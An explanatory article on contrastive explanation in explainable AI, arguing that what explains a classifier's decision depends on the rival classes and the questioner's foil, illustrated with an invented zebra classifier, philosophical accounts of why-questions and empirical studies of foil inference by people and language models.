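# How the set of competing classes shapes what counts as an explanation of a model's decision

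## A decision, its rivals and what an explanation has to cover

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one class from a list. For example, a classifier might sort photographs by the animal in them or biographies by profession. Explaining a classifier's decision means showing which features of the input led to the predicted class. This is a central task of explainable AI, which studies how people can understand the outputs of neural networks and other models whose calculations are too long to follow directly.

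A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the features that explain its decision depend on which other classes were competing. Stripes explain why a model labelled a photograph zebra rather than horse, but not why it chose zebra rather than tiger, because tigers have stripes too. Everyday explanations also depend on the alternatives. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give the example of Elmo, who drank water because he was thirsty. Thirst is a good explanation of why he drank water rather than nothing, but not of why he chose water over tea.

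A model's *class set* is all the answers it could have given in a particular case. A *rival class* is any answer in that set that the model did not choose.

### From features to a decision

The features of an input may be pixels, words, or the columns of a table. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) starts from the usual neural classifier, in which many layers first condense these features into a list of numbers. The last layer holds one row of weights for each class. Multiplying the numbers by a class's weights and adding up the products gives that class's *logit*, the raw score it gets before the model turns scores into probabilities. A class's logit therefore doesn't depend on the weights of the other classes.

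*Softmax* is the formula that turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

probability of class A = e^(logit of A) / (sum of e^(logit) over every class in the class set)

The probabilities sum to one, and each depends on all the logits. If an engineer adds a class without changing the existing logits, the probability of every old class falls. Softmax preserves the ranking of the logits, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. Dividing one class's probability by another's cancels their shared denominator, so the odds between two classes depend only on the difference between their logits. A feature that raises both logits equally therefore doesn't change those odds.

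Explanations of such a decision often take the form of an *attribution*, which gives each input feature a number measuring how much it contributed to a chosen output quantity. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish this from methods that trace an output back to training examples or to parts of the network. On an image, the numbers usually appear as a heatmap. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that an attribution divides up a single number, which they take to be the logit of one class when the model has many classes. The first item on their ten-item checklist for reporting attributions is the output analysed, but no item covers the rival classes. The checklist does include a baseline, but this is a reference *input*, such as a blurred copy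 of the photograph, and comparing the photograph with that copy is different from comparing zebra with horse.

A *sufficient reason* is a set of input features, none of them redundant, that when held fixed keeps the decision the same whatever the other features are. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives the example of a college admissions model. The model admits Greg, who passed the entrance exam, has applied before and has work experience, but lacks a high grade average. The exam and the earlier application together are a sufficient reason, because the model would admit Greg on those two facts whatever else were true of him. The exam and the work experience together are another. A single decision can have a great many sufficient reasons.

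Greg's case has only two outcomes, so admission has only one rival. With more classes, an explanation could rule out every rival or only some of them, and the standard definition leaves this choice implicit. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls a sufficient reason an "abductive explanation" and requires that every possible input that agrees with the actual one on the selected features get the same class. A single exception breaks this condition, whichever rival class it gets. The standard definition therefore requires an explanation to rule out every rival, even when the person who asked had only one in mind.

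### The zebra example

An invented classifier, small enough to check by hand, illustrates these ideas. It uses three features of an image: stripes (s), hooves (h) and a mane (m), each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its classes are zebra, horse, tiger and okapi, a striped-legged relative of the giraffe. Each feature present in the image adds 2 to the logit of every class that has that feature. Zebra's logit starts at 0, and the other three start at 1. The example image has stripes, hooves and a mane.

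| Class | Formula for the logit | Logit for this image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2s + 2h + 2m | 6 | 0.56 |
| Horse | 1 + 2h + 2m | 5 | 0.21 |
| Okapi | 1 + 2s + 2h | 5 | 0.21 |
| Tiger | 1 + 2s | 3 | 0.03 |

The model answers "zebra", which has a probability of e^6 / (e^6 + e^5 + e^5 + e^3) = 403.4 / 720.3, or about 0.56.

One way to explain why the model chose zebra is to attribute the zebra logit to features of the image. Measured from an image with none of the features, the attribution gives 2 points to stripes, 2 to hooves and 2 to the mane. This correctly accounts for the 6 points, but it is the same whichever rival class zebra is compared with, so it doesn't show what separated zebra from a particular alternative.

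The first comparison is with horse. The model scored zebra higher because of the stripes. Hooves and mane together add 4 points to both scores, so they cancel. Without the stripes, zebra would drop to 4 while horse stayed at 5, and horse would win.

When the rival is tiger, the stripes cancel out because they add 2 points to each class. Without them, zebra would have 4 points and tiger 1, so the gap would still be 3 points. Zebra beats tiger if the animal has either hooves or a mane. With only one of the two, zebra has 4 points and tiger 3, but with neither, zebra has 2 and loses. So "because it has hooves" and "because it has a mane" are both good answers, although neither feature is necessary on its own.

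In working models, too, any one of several features can be enough for a decision. White, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, studied a network that separates chest X-rays showing fluid around the lungs from healthy ones. They replaced regions of each X-ray with the matching regions of a computer-generated healthy version. In 17% of the X-rays, at least two regions were each enough on their own to keep the probability of disease above 0.99.

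Experiments on image models suggest that the zebra's equal scores are not just a product of round numbers, and that even in a large network an attribution for one class can fail to pick out what is distinctive about that class. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) tested a photograph containing both a zebra and an African elephant. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class's score backwards through the network to the pixels, produced the same heatmap for "zebra" as for "African elephant", highlighting both animals each time. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found much the same in a network that identifies bird species. They picked images at random from those where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. Heatmaps computed from the logits of the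 top two species looked alike except in intensity, but those computed from the softmax probabilities, which also depend on the rival classes' scores, were almost complementary.

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) offers a closer parallel to the zebra and the horse. It examines how a network tells beagles from English foxhounds, two breeds that it often confuses. The features are "concepts", recurring visual patterns that an algorithm extracts from the network's internal activity. One concept that ranked high for beagle in general mattered much less for the choice between the two breeds. Another favoured foxhound, though a reader of the ordinary scores might have taken it as evidence for beagle. Much of the evidence for "beagle" was evidence for any hound, and it raised both logits, as hooves and a mane do for zebra and horse.

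The choice of rival can also decide whether an auditor notices a bias. Jacovi and colleagues trained a language model to sort biographies into 27 professions, then masked the names and pronouns and measured how much this changed the model's preference for its chosen profession over each alternative. For biographies the model had labelled paralegal, masking lowered paralegal's share of the combined probability of paralegal and attorney by about 10.5 percentage points on average. When the alternative was composer, the change was about 0.02 points. Roughly nine in ten paralegals in the data were women, compared with a far smaller share of attorneys. An auditor who compared paralegal only with composer would have concluded that names and pronouns hardly affect the model's decisions.

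### The model's rivals and the questioner's foils

In a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", P is the *fact*, the outcome to be explained, which here is the model's actual decision. Q is the *foil*, the alternative that the questioner has in mind. Philosophers call the whole set of alternatives that a why-question presupposes, including the fact, its *contrast class*. The contrast class is distinct from the class set. The people who build a model decide which classes it can output, and those classes compete whether or not anyone asks about them. The questioner chooses the foil and may change it from one question to the next without any change to the model.

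Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, gives an imaginary dialogue in which a user asks about an alternative that is not one of the system's classes. The system sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. The user asks why it labelled one picture a spider instead of a beetle, and learns that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six. The user then points out that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the system did not choose octopus. The system replies that it only classifies arthropods. No feature of the picture could have answered that question, because octopus was not an available label. If someone asked why the zebra model did not answer "donkey", the honest reply would be of the same kind, and a heatmap presented as showing what ruled out the donkey would be misleading.

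More often, there are fewer foils than rivals. Suppose a zoo visitor wants to know only why the model labeled an image zebra rather than horse. "Because of the stripes" answers that question completely, but stripes don't guarantee the zebra label. An image with stripes and hooves but no mane gets 4 points for zebra and 5 for okapi, so the model labels it okapi. Although the visitor never mentioned okapis, zebra also had to outscore okapi for the model to label the visitor's image zebra.

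One could avoid this error by always explaining the choice against the full class set, but the answer would be longer and much of it would be irrelevant to the person who asked. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses a foil to filter the full explanation. (A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.) In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card on the way to getting coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you do that?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is why it fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, only two parts remain, that it had a card of its own and that it prefers using that one.

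Winikoff also counts a foil as valid only if the agent could have done it instead of the action it took. If the questioner names no foil, the method combines the reasons that hold against each valid one. This is a sensible default for classifiers too, where the valid foils are the rival classes. It is only a default, because questioners who name no foil usually have one in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, found that people guess that foil mainly from what they think could have happened instead. An explainer can guess wrong, and Jacovi and colleagues warn that a reader may also assume a different foil from the one the explanation addresses.

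A good explanation therefore states both the class set and the foil. For the zoo visitor, it might read: "The model could answer zebra, horse, tiger or okapi. It chose zebra rather than horse because the image shows stripes." The first sentence adds little length, and it shows the visitor which other animals the model could have named and that the stripes account for only one of the comparisons.

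Anyone producing or judging such an explanation can begin by writing down the question with its fact and its foil. The second step is to find which features suffice for the decision against the classes that matter, since the sufficient features can change with the class set. The third is to score the individual features against one rival or against all of them. The fourth is to test the explanation by removing, adding or replacing a class and checking whether the same features still account for the choice. The same steps apply to language models in the same order, but it is harder to establish what the alternatives were. They may be an entire vocabulary, a list of options in the user's prompt, or possible answers that nobody has written down.

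## Stating the question: why this rather than that

Writing down a fact and a foil is harder than it sounds because philosophers disagree about what a why-question contains and what counts as an answer to it. As a result, two people who follow different accounts can pick out different features of the same image and both think they have explained its label.

### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats every explanation as an answer to a why-question, and defines such a question by three things:

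question = (topic P, contrast class X, relevance relation R)

He calls the fact to be explained the *topic*. The *relevance relation* R specifies the kind of reason the questioner wants. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Whoever gives it claims that P is true, everything else in X is false, A is true, and A is a reason of the kind R specifies.

The same words can express several of these questions. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may mean "rather than the pear", and then it helps to know that Eve offered him an apple. If they mean "rather than refusing it", the answer has to give a motive. The relevance relation, or the kind of reason requested, can change too. "Because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" both explain why blood circulates, but to people with different interests. Someone who asks "why did the model answer zebra?"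 may want features of the image or the training photographs that taught the model about stripes. An explainer has to settle which question is meant before choosing a method.

For van Fraassen, a why-question arises only when the accepted background information implies that its topic is true and the alternatives are false. Suppose a photo-tagging program can attach several labels to one picture, and it attached both "zebra" and "grass". If someone asks why it chose zebra rather than grass, the question should be corrected instead of answered, because the program attached both labels.

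The best-known objection to this theory concerns the relevance relation, R. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued in 1987 that van Fraassen places no limits on R, and that without limits almost anything can explain almost anything. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) describes Kitcher and Salmon's example, in which the topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class contains the other dates in that year, and R is astral influence. A true description of the planets' positions then counts as a relevant answer.

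Lloyd and Anderson reply that Kitcher and Salmon overlooked a limit that van Fraassen had stated. A factor can be relevant to an explanation only if it is relevant according to accepted science, and the questioner's interests then narrow down the factors that meet this condition. Astrology is not accepted science, so the right response is to reject the question. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context. The reply works, but it makes the limit only as good as current science. Lloyd and Anderson accept this, and hold that someone with no scientific grounds for ruling out astral influence should not reject the question. They add that there is no better way to find out which relations are objective than to consult the best available theories.

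People who explain classifiers have an advantage because they can run the model again. They can define the relevance relation R as "changing this feature changes the model's scores" and check each proposed reason against it. "Because there is savannah grass in the background" is relevant only if the grass affects the scores, even if it is true and sounds plausible.

An explanation can fail this test even when it consists of text that the model used. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* examines systems in which one component selects words from a text and another classifies the text from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network on only the *positions* of the selected words, and it predicted the systems' decisions better than chance. On a four-way news task, it correctly predicted about 42% of one system's decisions, against 25% for guessing.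 The design allowed the classifying component to rely on the positions too, although this result doesn't prove that it did. Readers naturally assume that the words themselves are the reason for the decision.

### How much an answer favours the fact

A relevant answer can still be weak. For van Fraassen, the best possible answer, together with background theory, implies that the topic is true and every alternative is false. If an answer can't do this, it can still be good if it shifts probability from the alternatives to the topic. It should raise the topic's lowest odds against any alternative and reduce the number of alternatives at those lowest odds. Van Fraassen offers no formula for combining these two criteria.

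The table gives the invented zebra classifier's logits for the full image and for versions with one feature missing. The odds between two classes are e raised to the difference between their logits.

| Image | Zebra | Horse | Okapi | Tiger | Zebra's lowest odds | Rivals at those odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2.7 to 1 | 2 |
| No stripes | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.37 to 1 | 1 |
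| No hooves | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.7 to 1 | 3 |
| No mane | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.37 to 1 | 1 |

Adding either the stripes or the mane to an image that lacks only that feature raises zebra's lowest odds against any rival from 0.37 to 2.7. Adding the hooves to an image that lacks only them leaves the lowest odds unchanged, but reduces the number of closest rivals from three to two. Yet the attribution of the zebra logit gave each feature 2 points.

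An answer can even favour the topic while making it less probable. In one of van Fraassen's examples there are a thousand possible outcomes, and ten of them, including the one that occurred, start with a probability of 0.099 each. The answer lowers the actual outcome's probability to 0.090 but drops its nine close competitors far below that, to less than 0.001 each if the remaining 0.91 is spread evenly over the other 999 outcomes. Similarly, in a classifier with a thousand classes, a feature that eliminates zebra's nearest rivals but slightly raises the probabilities of hundreds of distant ones may make zebra less probable and still be a good answer to "why zebra rather than horse?"

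### Lipton's difference condition

Peter Lipton proposed a more specific test in 1990, the *difference condition*. *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) quotes it as requiring an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q". This means citing something that helped to cause P and has no "corresponding event" in the history of not-Q, which is what actually happened where Q did not.

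The standard illustration is paresis, a brain disease that can develop in the late stages of untreated syphilis. Most people with untreated syphilis never get it. Kitcher traces the case to Michael Scriven and treats it as the model example of explaining a very unlikely event. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton supposes that Smith contracted paresis and Jones did not, and that only Smith had untreated syphilis. The syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones became ill, because it is a cause of Smith's paresis and nothing corresponds to it in Jones's medical history. If Jones had also had syphilis, Smith's syphilis would not explain the contrast, although it would still be a cause of his illness.

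So a reason can explain an outcome against one foil without being enough to guarantee it. Syphilis does not even make paresis likely, yet it fully explains the paresis when the foil is Jones. It does not explain it when the foil is a third person who had syphilis and escaped paresis.

Lipton describes this as "sufficiency on the cheap". Without a foil, an explainer who wanted to guarantee an outcome would have to list every condition it depended on, which is rarely possible outside simple systems. A foil makes much of that list unnecessary, because the question holds fixed whatever the two cases have in common, even if the questioner doesn't know what that is. But the answer is only as general as the comparison, as in the zoo visitor example, where the appeal to stripes left out okapi.

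Applying the condition to a classifier requires deciding what counts as a "corresponding event". One natural candidate is the same feature's contribution to the foil's logit. By that measure, stripes distinguish zebra from horse, but hooves don't. Lipton admits that he has no general definition of correspondence, however, and he leaves open how to handle several differences at once, or differences with opposite effects. Both problems are routine in classifiers, where thousands of features may separate two classes.

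### Does the contrast add anything?

According to Miller, Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" is the ordinary question "why P and not Q?", and that answering it needs no special theory.

This reading causes a problem for any model that gives exactly one label. If the model answers "zebra", it answers neither "horse" nor "tiger", so "zebra and not horse" is true in exactly the same cases as "zebra and not tiger" and plain "zebra". If the contrast meant only the conjunction, all three questions would have the same answer. But stripes explain why the model answered "zebra" rather than "horse", not why it answered "zebra" rather than "tiger", because tigers also have stripes.

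Lipton also argues against a related idea, which he calls the exclusion model. On this model, an explainer accounts for the fact alone, then adds that the foil could not have occurred because the fact did. This fails for Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness did not protect Jones. It also fails when the fact and the foil cannot both occur. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he and Williams run well but Christie does not. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams, even though his victory excluded both. A heatmap for the zebra logit, presented with the remark that the model can output only one label, has the same defect, because it stays the same whichever rival label the reader has in mind.

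Miller adds that explaining a conjunction can require more knowledge than explaining a contrast. Someone who knows only that an insect in a picture has four wings can correctly explain why a classifier labelled it a bee rather than a fly, since flies have two. A full explanation of "bee and not fly" would need to include both what caused the classifier to choose "bee" and what caused it not to choose "fly".

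Lewis takes a more moderate position in *Causal Explanation*. He holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which is too large to give in full. The foil determines what to leave out, namely anything that would also have belonged to the causal history of the alternative. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it would have been a cause of visiting the other cities too, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne instead. On this account, the foil selects among an event's causes without changing what they are.

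Lipton grants that Lewis's test is better than the exclusion model but finds it too permissive. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would still be a cause of his going to Monash, and would still not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it passes the test. Yet it doesn't explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Smith's syphilis also passes even if Jones had syphilis too, because Smith's infection would not have caused Jones's paresis. Requiring the foil to lack any cause of the same *type* is too strict. If Lewis only goes where people invite him, an invitation would have been among the causes of his going to Oxford, so this version would rule out the Monash invitation even when it was the only one. Lipton's own condition avoids both errors because it depends on what actually happened. The Monash invitation explains the choice only if Oxford did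 not send one.

Lewis and Lipton give the same verdict on the zebra and the horse, but their tests can disagree when different features support different classes. Imagine that the photographed animal also wears a bridle, which adds half a point to horse and nothing to zebra, much as stripes add 2 points to zebra and nothing to horse. Zebra still wins, by 6 points to 5.5. By Lewis's test, the stripes still explain why the model classified the animal as a zebra rather than a horse. By Lipton's test, it depends on whether the bridle "corresponds" to the stripes, as Oxford's invitation corresponded to Monash's. Whichever account is right, an explanation that mentioned the stripes but omitted the bridle would mislead the reader about how close the decision was.

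Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes an ongoing dispute between philosophers who hold that all scientific explanations are contrastive and those who hold that none really is, as well as a compatibilist view that treats the disagreement as merely linguistic. Explaining a classifier's decision doesn't require settling this dispute. Even if "rather than horse" is only a way of selecting causes, it selects different ones from "rather than tiger", so the foil has to appear in the explanation.

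### Contrast when the outcome is a matter of chance

Lewis sharply distinguishes plain from contrastive questions about chance events. A chance event has a causal history, so people can explain why it happened. But they cannot explain why it happened *rather than* another possible outcome of the same process, whatever the probabilities, because both outcomes would have had the same history and there is no difference to cite.

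Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls it untenable to accept that undetermined events have explanations but deny that they have contrastive ones. Hitchcock's earlier paper, *The role of contrast in causal and explanatory claims*, uses a theory in which causes affect the probabilities of their effects to account for contrasts in both causal claims and explanations. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, argues that contrastive questions nevertheless place a new kind of limit on what probabilistic hypotheses can explain.

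This problem doesn't arise for a classifier that always picks the highest score, but it does when a program draws its answer at random according to the model's probabilities, as language models often do. If the zebra classifier worked this way, it would answer "horse" about one time in five for the same image. When it drew "zebra", Lewis would say that the stripes help explain the answer but not why it was zebra rather than horse. Someone who agrees with Hitchcock could point out that the stripes raised the odds of zebra over horse from 0.37 to 2.7.

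An explainer can avoid much of this problem by choosing more carefully which fact to explain. The model calculates the odds without any randomness, and stripes fully explain why zebra had better odds than horse. Why zebra came up this time also depends on the random draw, which no feature of the image explains.

### Which alternatives can serve as foils

A foil is usually much narrower than the denial of the fact. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* gives the example of Elmo drinking a glass of water. "Elmo did not drink water" would be true if he had drunk nothing, drunk tea, or poured the water over a plant. Thirst does not explain why he drank water rather than tea, so that foil requires another reason, perhaps that he had no kettle.

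Alan Garfinkel, one of the first philosophers to defend contrastive explanation, illustrated the point with the bank robber Willie Sutton. A journalist supposedly asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that that was where the money was. As Miller retells it, this answers why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all. Garfinkel called a specific foil a "limited negation". Lipton explains that limiting the negation helps because, to say what made a difference to an event, we have to consider how things would have been if it had not occurred. Johnson might have lost the race in many ways, so "what would have been different if he had lost?" has no definite answer, while "what would have been different if he had lost to Christie?" is far easier to answer.

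A classifier with a fixed list of classes is unusual because an explainer can go through every alternative to its answer. If the classes are zebra, horse, okapi and tiger, "not zebra" means one of the other three. But countless changes to the photograph would make the model stop answering "zebra". Naming horse as the foil narrows these to the changes that would make it answer "horse".

Eric Barnes proposed in 1994 that "why P rather than Q?" is a sensible question only if P and Q are possible outcomes of a single type of causal process. It is odd to ask why Johnson won the race rather than interest rates falling, because no single type of process has both as possible outcomes. All the classes in a model's class set pass this test because the same calculation can produce any of them, but a label outside the set fails it.

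Jonathan Schaffer's 2005 paper *Contrastive Causation* goes further and argues that causation itself is contrastive. In his account, a causal claim has four parts: one event *rather than* another causes one effect *rather than* another. "The stripes caused the zebra label" therefore omits two parts, the label that "zebra" is compared with and what would have been there instead of the stripes. With a plain coat, the model might have answered "horse", while with spots it might have answered "leopard" if the class set includes leopard.

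Lewis would reply that the contrasts belong to the conversation, not the causes. Either way, an explanation should state its foil. Methods that measure a feature's effect by removing it must put something in its place, such as grey pixels, a blurred patch or a plain coat. The result can depend on that replacement as well as on the foil, so the explanation should state the replacement too.

### A formal definition for models

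Miller turns Lipton's condition into a definition that applies to computer systems. The definition uses *structural causal models*, sets of equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. Roughly, an *actual cause* of an outcome is a set of variables with their actual values such that changing those values, while holding certain other variables at their actual values, would prevent the outcome. The set must contain no unnecessary variables. Any portion of an actual cause is a *partial cause*.

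A contrastive cause is a pair. It takes one set of variables and gives them two sets of values, the actual ones and the ones that would have gone with the foil. The pair must meet five conditions:

1. The actual values are a partial cause of the fact.
2. The foil is false in the actual situation.
3. There is a possible change to the model's variables after which the alternative values would be a partial cause of the foil.
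4. The actual and alternative values have nothing in common.
5. No larger set of variables meets the other four conditions.

The fourth condition is Lipton's difference. Miller illustrates the definition with his arthropod classifier, which looks up an animal's features in a table. A bee has six legs, a stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and four wings. A fly matches it except that it has no stinger and only two wings. So the model classified the animal as a bee rather than a fly because of the stinger and the four wings. The explanation omits the legs and eyes because bees and flies share them.

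The same example also shows how much changing the foil can change the explanation. The classifier answers "unknown" for any combination of features that is not in its table. Changing any one of the bee's five features, even the number of legs, therefore stops it answering "bee", so all five count as causes of the label. An answer to "why bee rather than anything else?" could list all five as necessary, while an answer to "why bee rather than fly?" lists only two. Both of those would have to change together to produce "fly", because an animal with four wings and no stinger is also "unknown".

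The third condition is that the foil must be possible. If no change to the variables could make the model give the answer the questioner has in mind, no contrastive cause exists. In that case, Miller recommends telling the questioner that the foil is infeasible, as the system in his earlier dialogue did when the user asked about an octopus.

### Comparing two actual cases

So far the foil has been something that did not happen. People also ask why the model gave one answer for this image and a different answer for that one. Miller calls these *bi-factual* questions, because both outcomes are facts, and calls the second outcome a *surrogate* instead of a foil. In a study he cites, some intensive care doctors who used an AI system for diagnosis wanted to see earlier patients with similar symptoms, whether or not the diagnosis had been the same. In 2021 Miller knew of no work in explainable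 AI on such questions.

*Explanation's Many Contrasts* points out that the paresis case involves two contrast classes of the same form. Smith either gets paresis or doesn't, Jones either gets paresis or doesn't, and the two cases turned out differently. The paper calls this a "contrast of parallels". To explain it, the explainer looks for something that one patient had and the other lacked. This approach needs adjusting for classifiers, because asking why an image got one label rather than another involves only one image. The explainer then has to compare the support that the same features gave to two classes.

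Lipton concedes that his condition works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare, and that it is unclear how to apply it to, say, why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. Miller addresses this by using the model to construct the missing case. Its equations can be solved with different values to work out what would have produced the foil.

Bi-factual questions can also involve two versions of a model. Miller gives the example of a model that labels the same input differently after being retrained on new data. The same kind of question applies when the class set changes. If the zebra classifier gained a class and then changed its answer for an old photograph, the photograph could not explain the change, because the two situations differ only in which answers were available.

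Having two real cases makes a question concrete, but not always easier to answer. Two photographs may differ in lighting, background, angle and thousands of other details, most of which had no influence on the labels. A good surrogate therefore resembles the case at hand as closely as possible, just as a good control group resembles the treatment group.

### One foil, several or everything else

For a given image, whoever asks the question can contrast the fact with one rival class, a few, or all the others.

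A single foil suits someone who wants to repair a mistake. Lipton imagines a car that belches thick black smoke. A complete list of the smoke's causes would help the owner little, because many of them, such as fuel reaching the engine, also make the car run. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking *rather than running normally*. Similarly, a developer whose model has labelled a horse "zebra" needs to know why it chose that label rather than the correct one, because features that support both classes don't need fixing.

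When a question has several foils, one reason may or may not cover them all. Lewis's invitation explains equally well why he went where he did rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. In the zebra classifier, stripes account for the lead over horse and the mane accounts for the lead over okapi, so a question that mentions both animals needs both features in its answer. It is clearer to give a reason for each foil, and to say so when two foils share one. It would be a mistake to present the one feature that best separates zebra from horse and okapi together as the explanation.

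Comparing the chosen class with "everything else" can mean comparing it with each rival in turn, or pooling the rivals and asking why the model chose zebra over all of them combined. In the example, pooling compares a probability of 0.56 for zebra with 0.44 for the others. A pooled comparison gives one short answer, but it hides which rival came closest and lets one strong competitor dominate the result. It suits a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat the animal as a zebra, better than a question about why the model confused two particular classes.

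Some classes make sense only in comparison with all the others. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* notes that a system can learn to choose a class by default, when it finds no evidence for the rest. For example, a model that sorts customer emails into "billing", "delivery" and "other" may have learned nothing distinctive about "other". There may then be no word in an email that explains why the model chose that label. It chose "other" because the email contained nothing about payments, which ruled out billing, and nothing about parcels, which ruled out delivery. A customer who expected the billing team to reply needs to know only that the email contained nothing about payments.

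## Choosing the foil the questioner has in mind

Most people who ask why something happened don't say what they are contrasting it with. Willie Sutton supposedly picked the wrong foil when he told a journalist that he robbed banks "because that's where the money is".

The exchange is probably a journalist's invention, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. O'Toole (2013), in *I rob banks because that's where the money is*, traced it to a magazine article from January 1951. Sutton denied the remark in his 1976 memoir, where his answer was "Because I enjoyed it." But O'Toole also found an interview from March 1952 that attributes the line to Sutton in a setting where it is a good answer to "why banks rather than jewels?" Sutton had been stealing jewels from society women, but the jewels were getting hard to sell, so he went back to banks.

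### How people infer an unstated foil

Besch and Gerstenberg studied how listeners work out which foil a questioner means. They recruited 200 people online and wrote 15 vignettes, three versions each of five short scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window in a hot room and someone asks why. The participants were split into four groups of about 50, which answered different questions about the same 15 vignettes by choosing one of three options for each. One group said which foil the questioner had in mind. The other three answered the questions in this table, which also shows how well their answers matched the first group's choices.

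| Question | Correlation with choice of foil | Variation in foil choices explained |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen next? | 0.58 | 33% |
| Which alternative is closest to what happened? | 0.62 | 37% |
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 | 67% |

The first and third questions sound alike, and the answers to them were strongly correlated (0.86). They differ because people answer the third one after learning the outcome, which gives them new information. In one version of the window scenario, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anything happens, Frank seems as likely to act as Sally. Once Sally has opened the window, readers know that she was willing to do something about the heat, perhaps because she was hot too or wanted to do Frank a favour. *Sally* turning on the air conditioning now stands out as the alternative, so "why did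 Sally open the window?" probably means "why didn't she use the air conditioning?"

A second analysis, which predicted individual choices instead of percentages, showed a clearer difference between the two questions. Answers about what could have happened instead were far better at predicting people's choice of foil than a baseline that gave all three options the same chance, while answers about what could happen next were worse than the baseline.

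The study used only five basic scenarios, and participants chose foils from prepared lists instead of thinking of their own. They also read the questions, so they couldn't hear the stress that often indicates the foil in speech. Someone who asks "Why did *Sally* open the window?" wants to know why Sally opened it rather than someone else.

### Whether language models infer the same foil

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same vignettes to four language models, sampling 50 answers to each question. They compared each model's most common choice of foil with the most common human choice. Llama-3.1-70B matched the human choice in 12 of the 15 vignettes, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5. Picking at random from three options would give 5 matches on average. All four models are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

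The researchers also tested whether a model's answers to the other three questions predicted its own choice of foil. For all four models, none of the three sets of answers predicted the choice better than the equal-chances baseline. This test heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, so the result doesn't mean the answers were unrelated to the choices. GPT-5.2's and Llama's answers about what could have happened instead still explained 37% and 31% of the variation in their choices of foil, about half the human figure. But a developer can't assume a model will answer the question the user meant just because it gives a sensible list of alternatives. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil themselves.

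### What a foil does for the person who gets the explanation

The most obvious benefit of a foil is a shorter answer. Winikoff measured this for BDI agents, whose full explanations a foil can filter, using 1,000 randomly generated goal trees, which set out an agent's goals and the ways of achieving them. For every action in each tree, Winikoff compared the full explanation with the explanation against each valid foil. As full explanations grew beyond ten reasons, the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length, so foils shortened the longest explanations most.

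Winikoff then tested whether people are better off with the shorter answers. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group got full explanations of what the system did, another got contrastive explanations and a third got none. Winikoff discarded careless or inconsistent responses and analysed the remaining 104 of 161.

People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who read full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and median trust in the drone was 3.67 and 3.17. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Winikoff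 suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. The lower confidence was undesirable here because the systems had acted sensibly, but it would have been appropriate if they had made a mistake.

At the end of the survey, all participants saw full and contrastive explanations side by side. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. The full explanation had lowered confidence in the two scenarios where they preferred it, so asking people which explanation they like does not show how an explanation will affect them.

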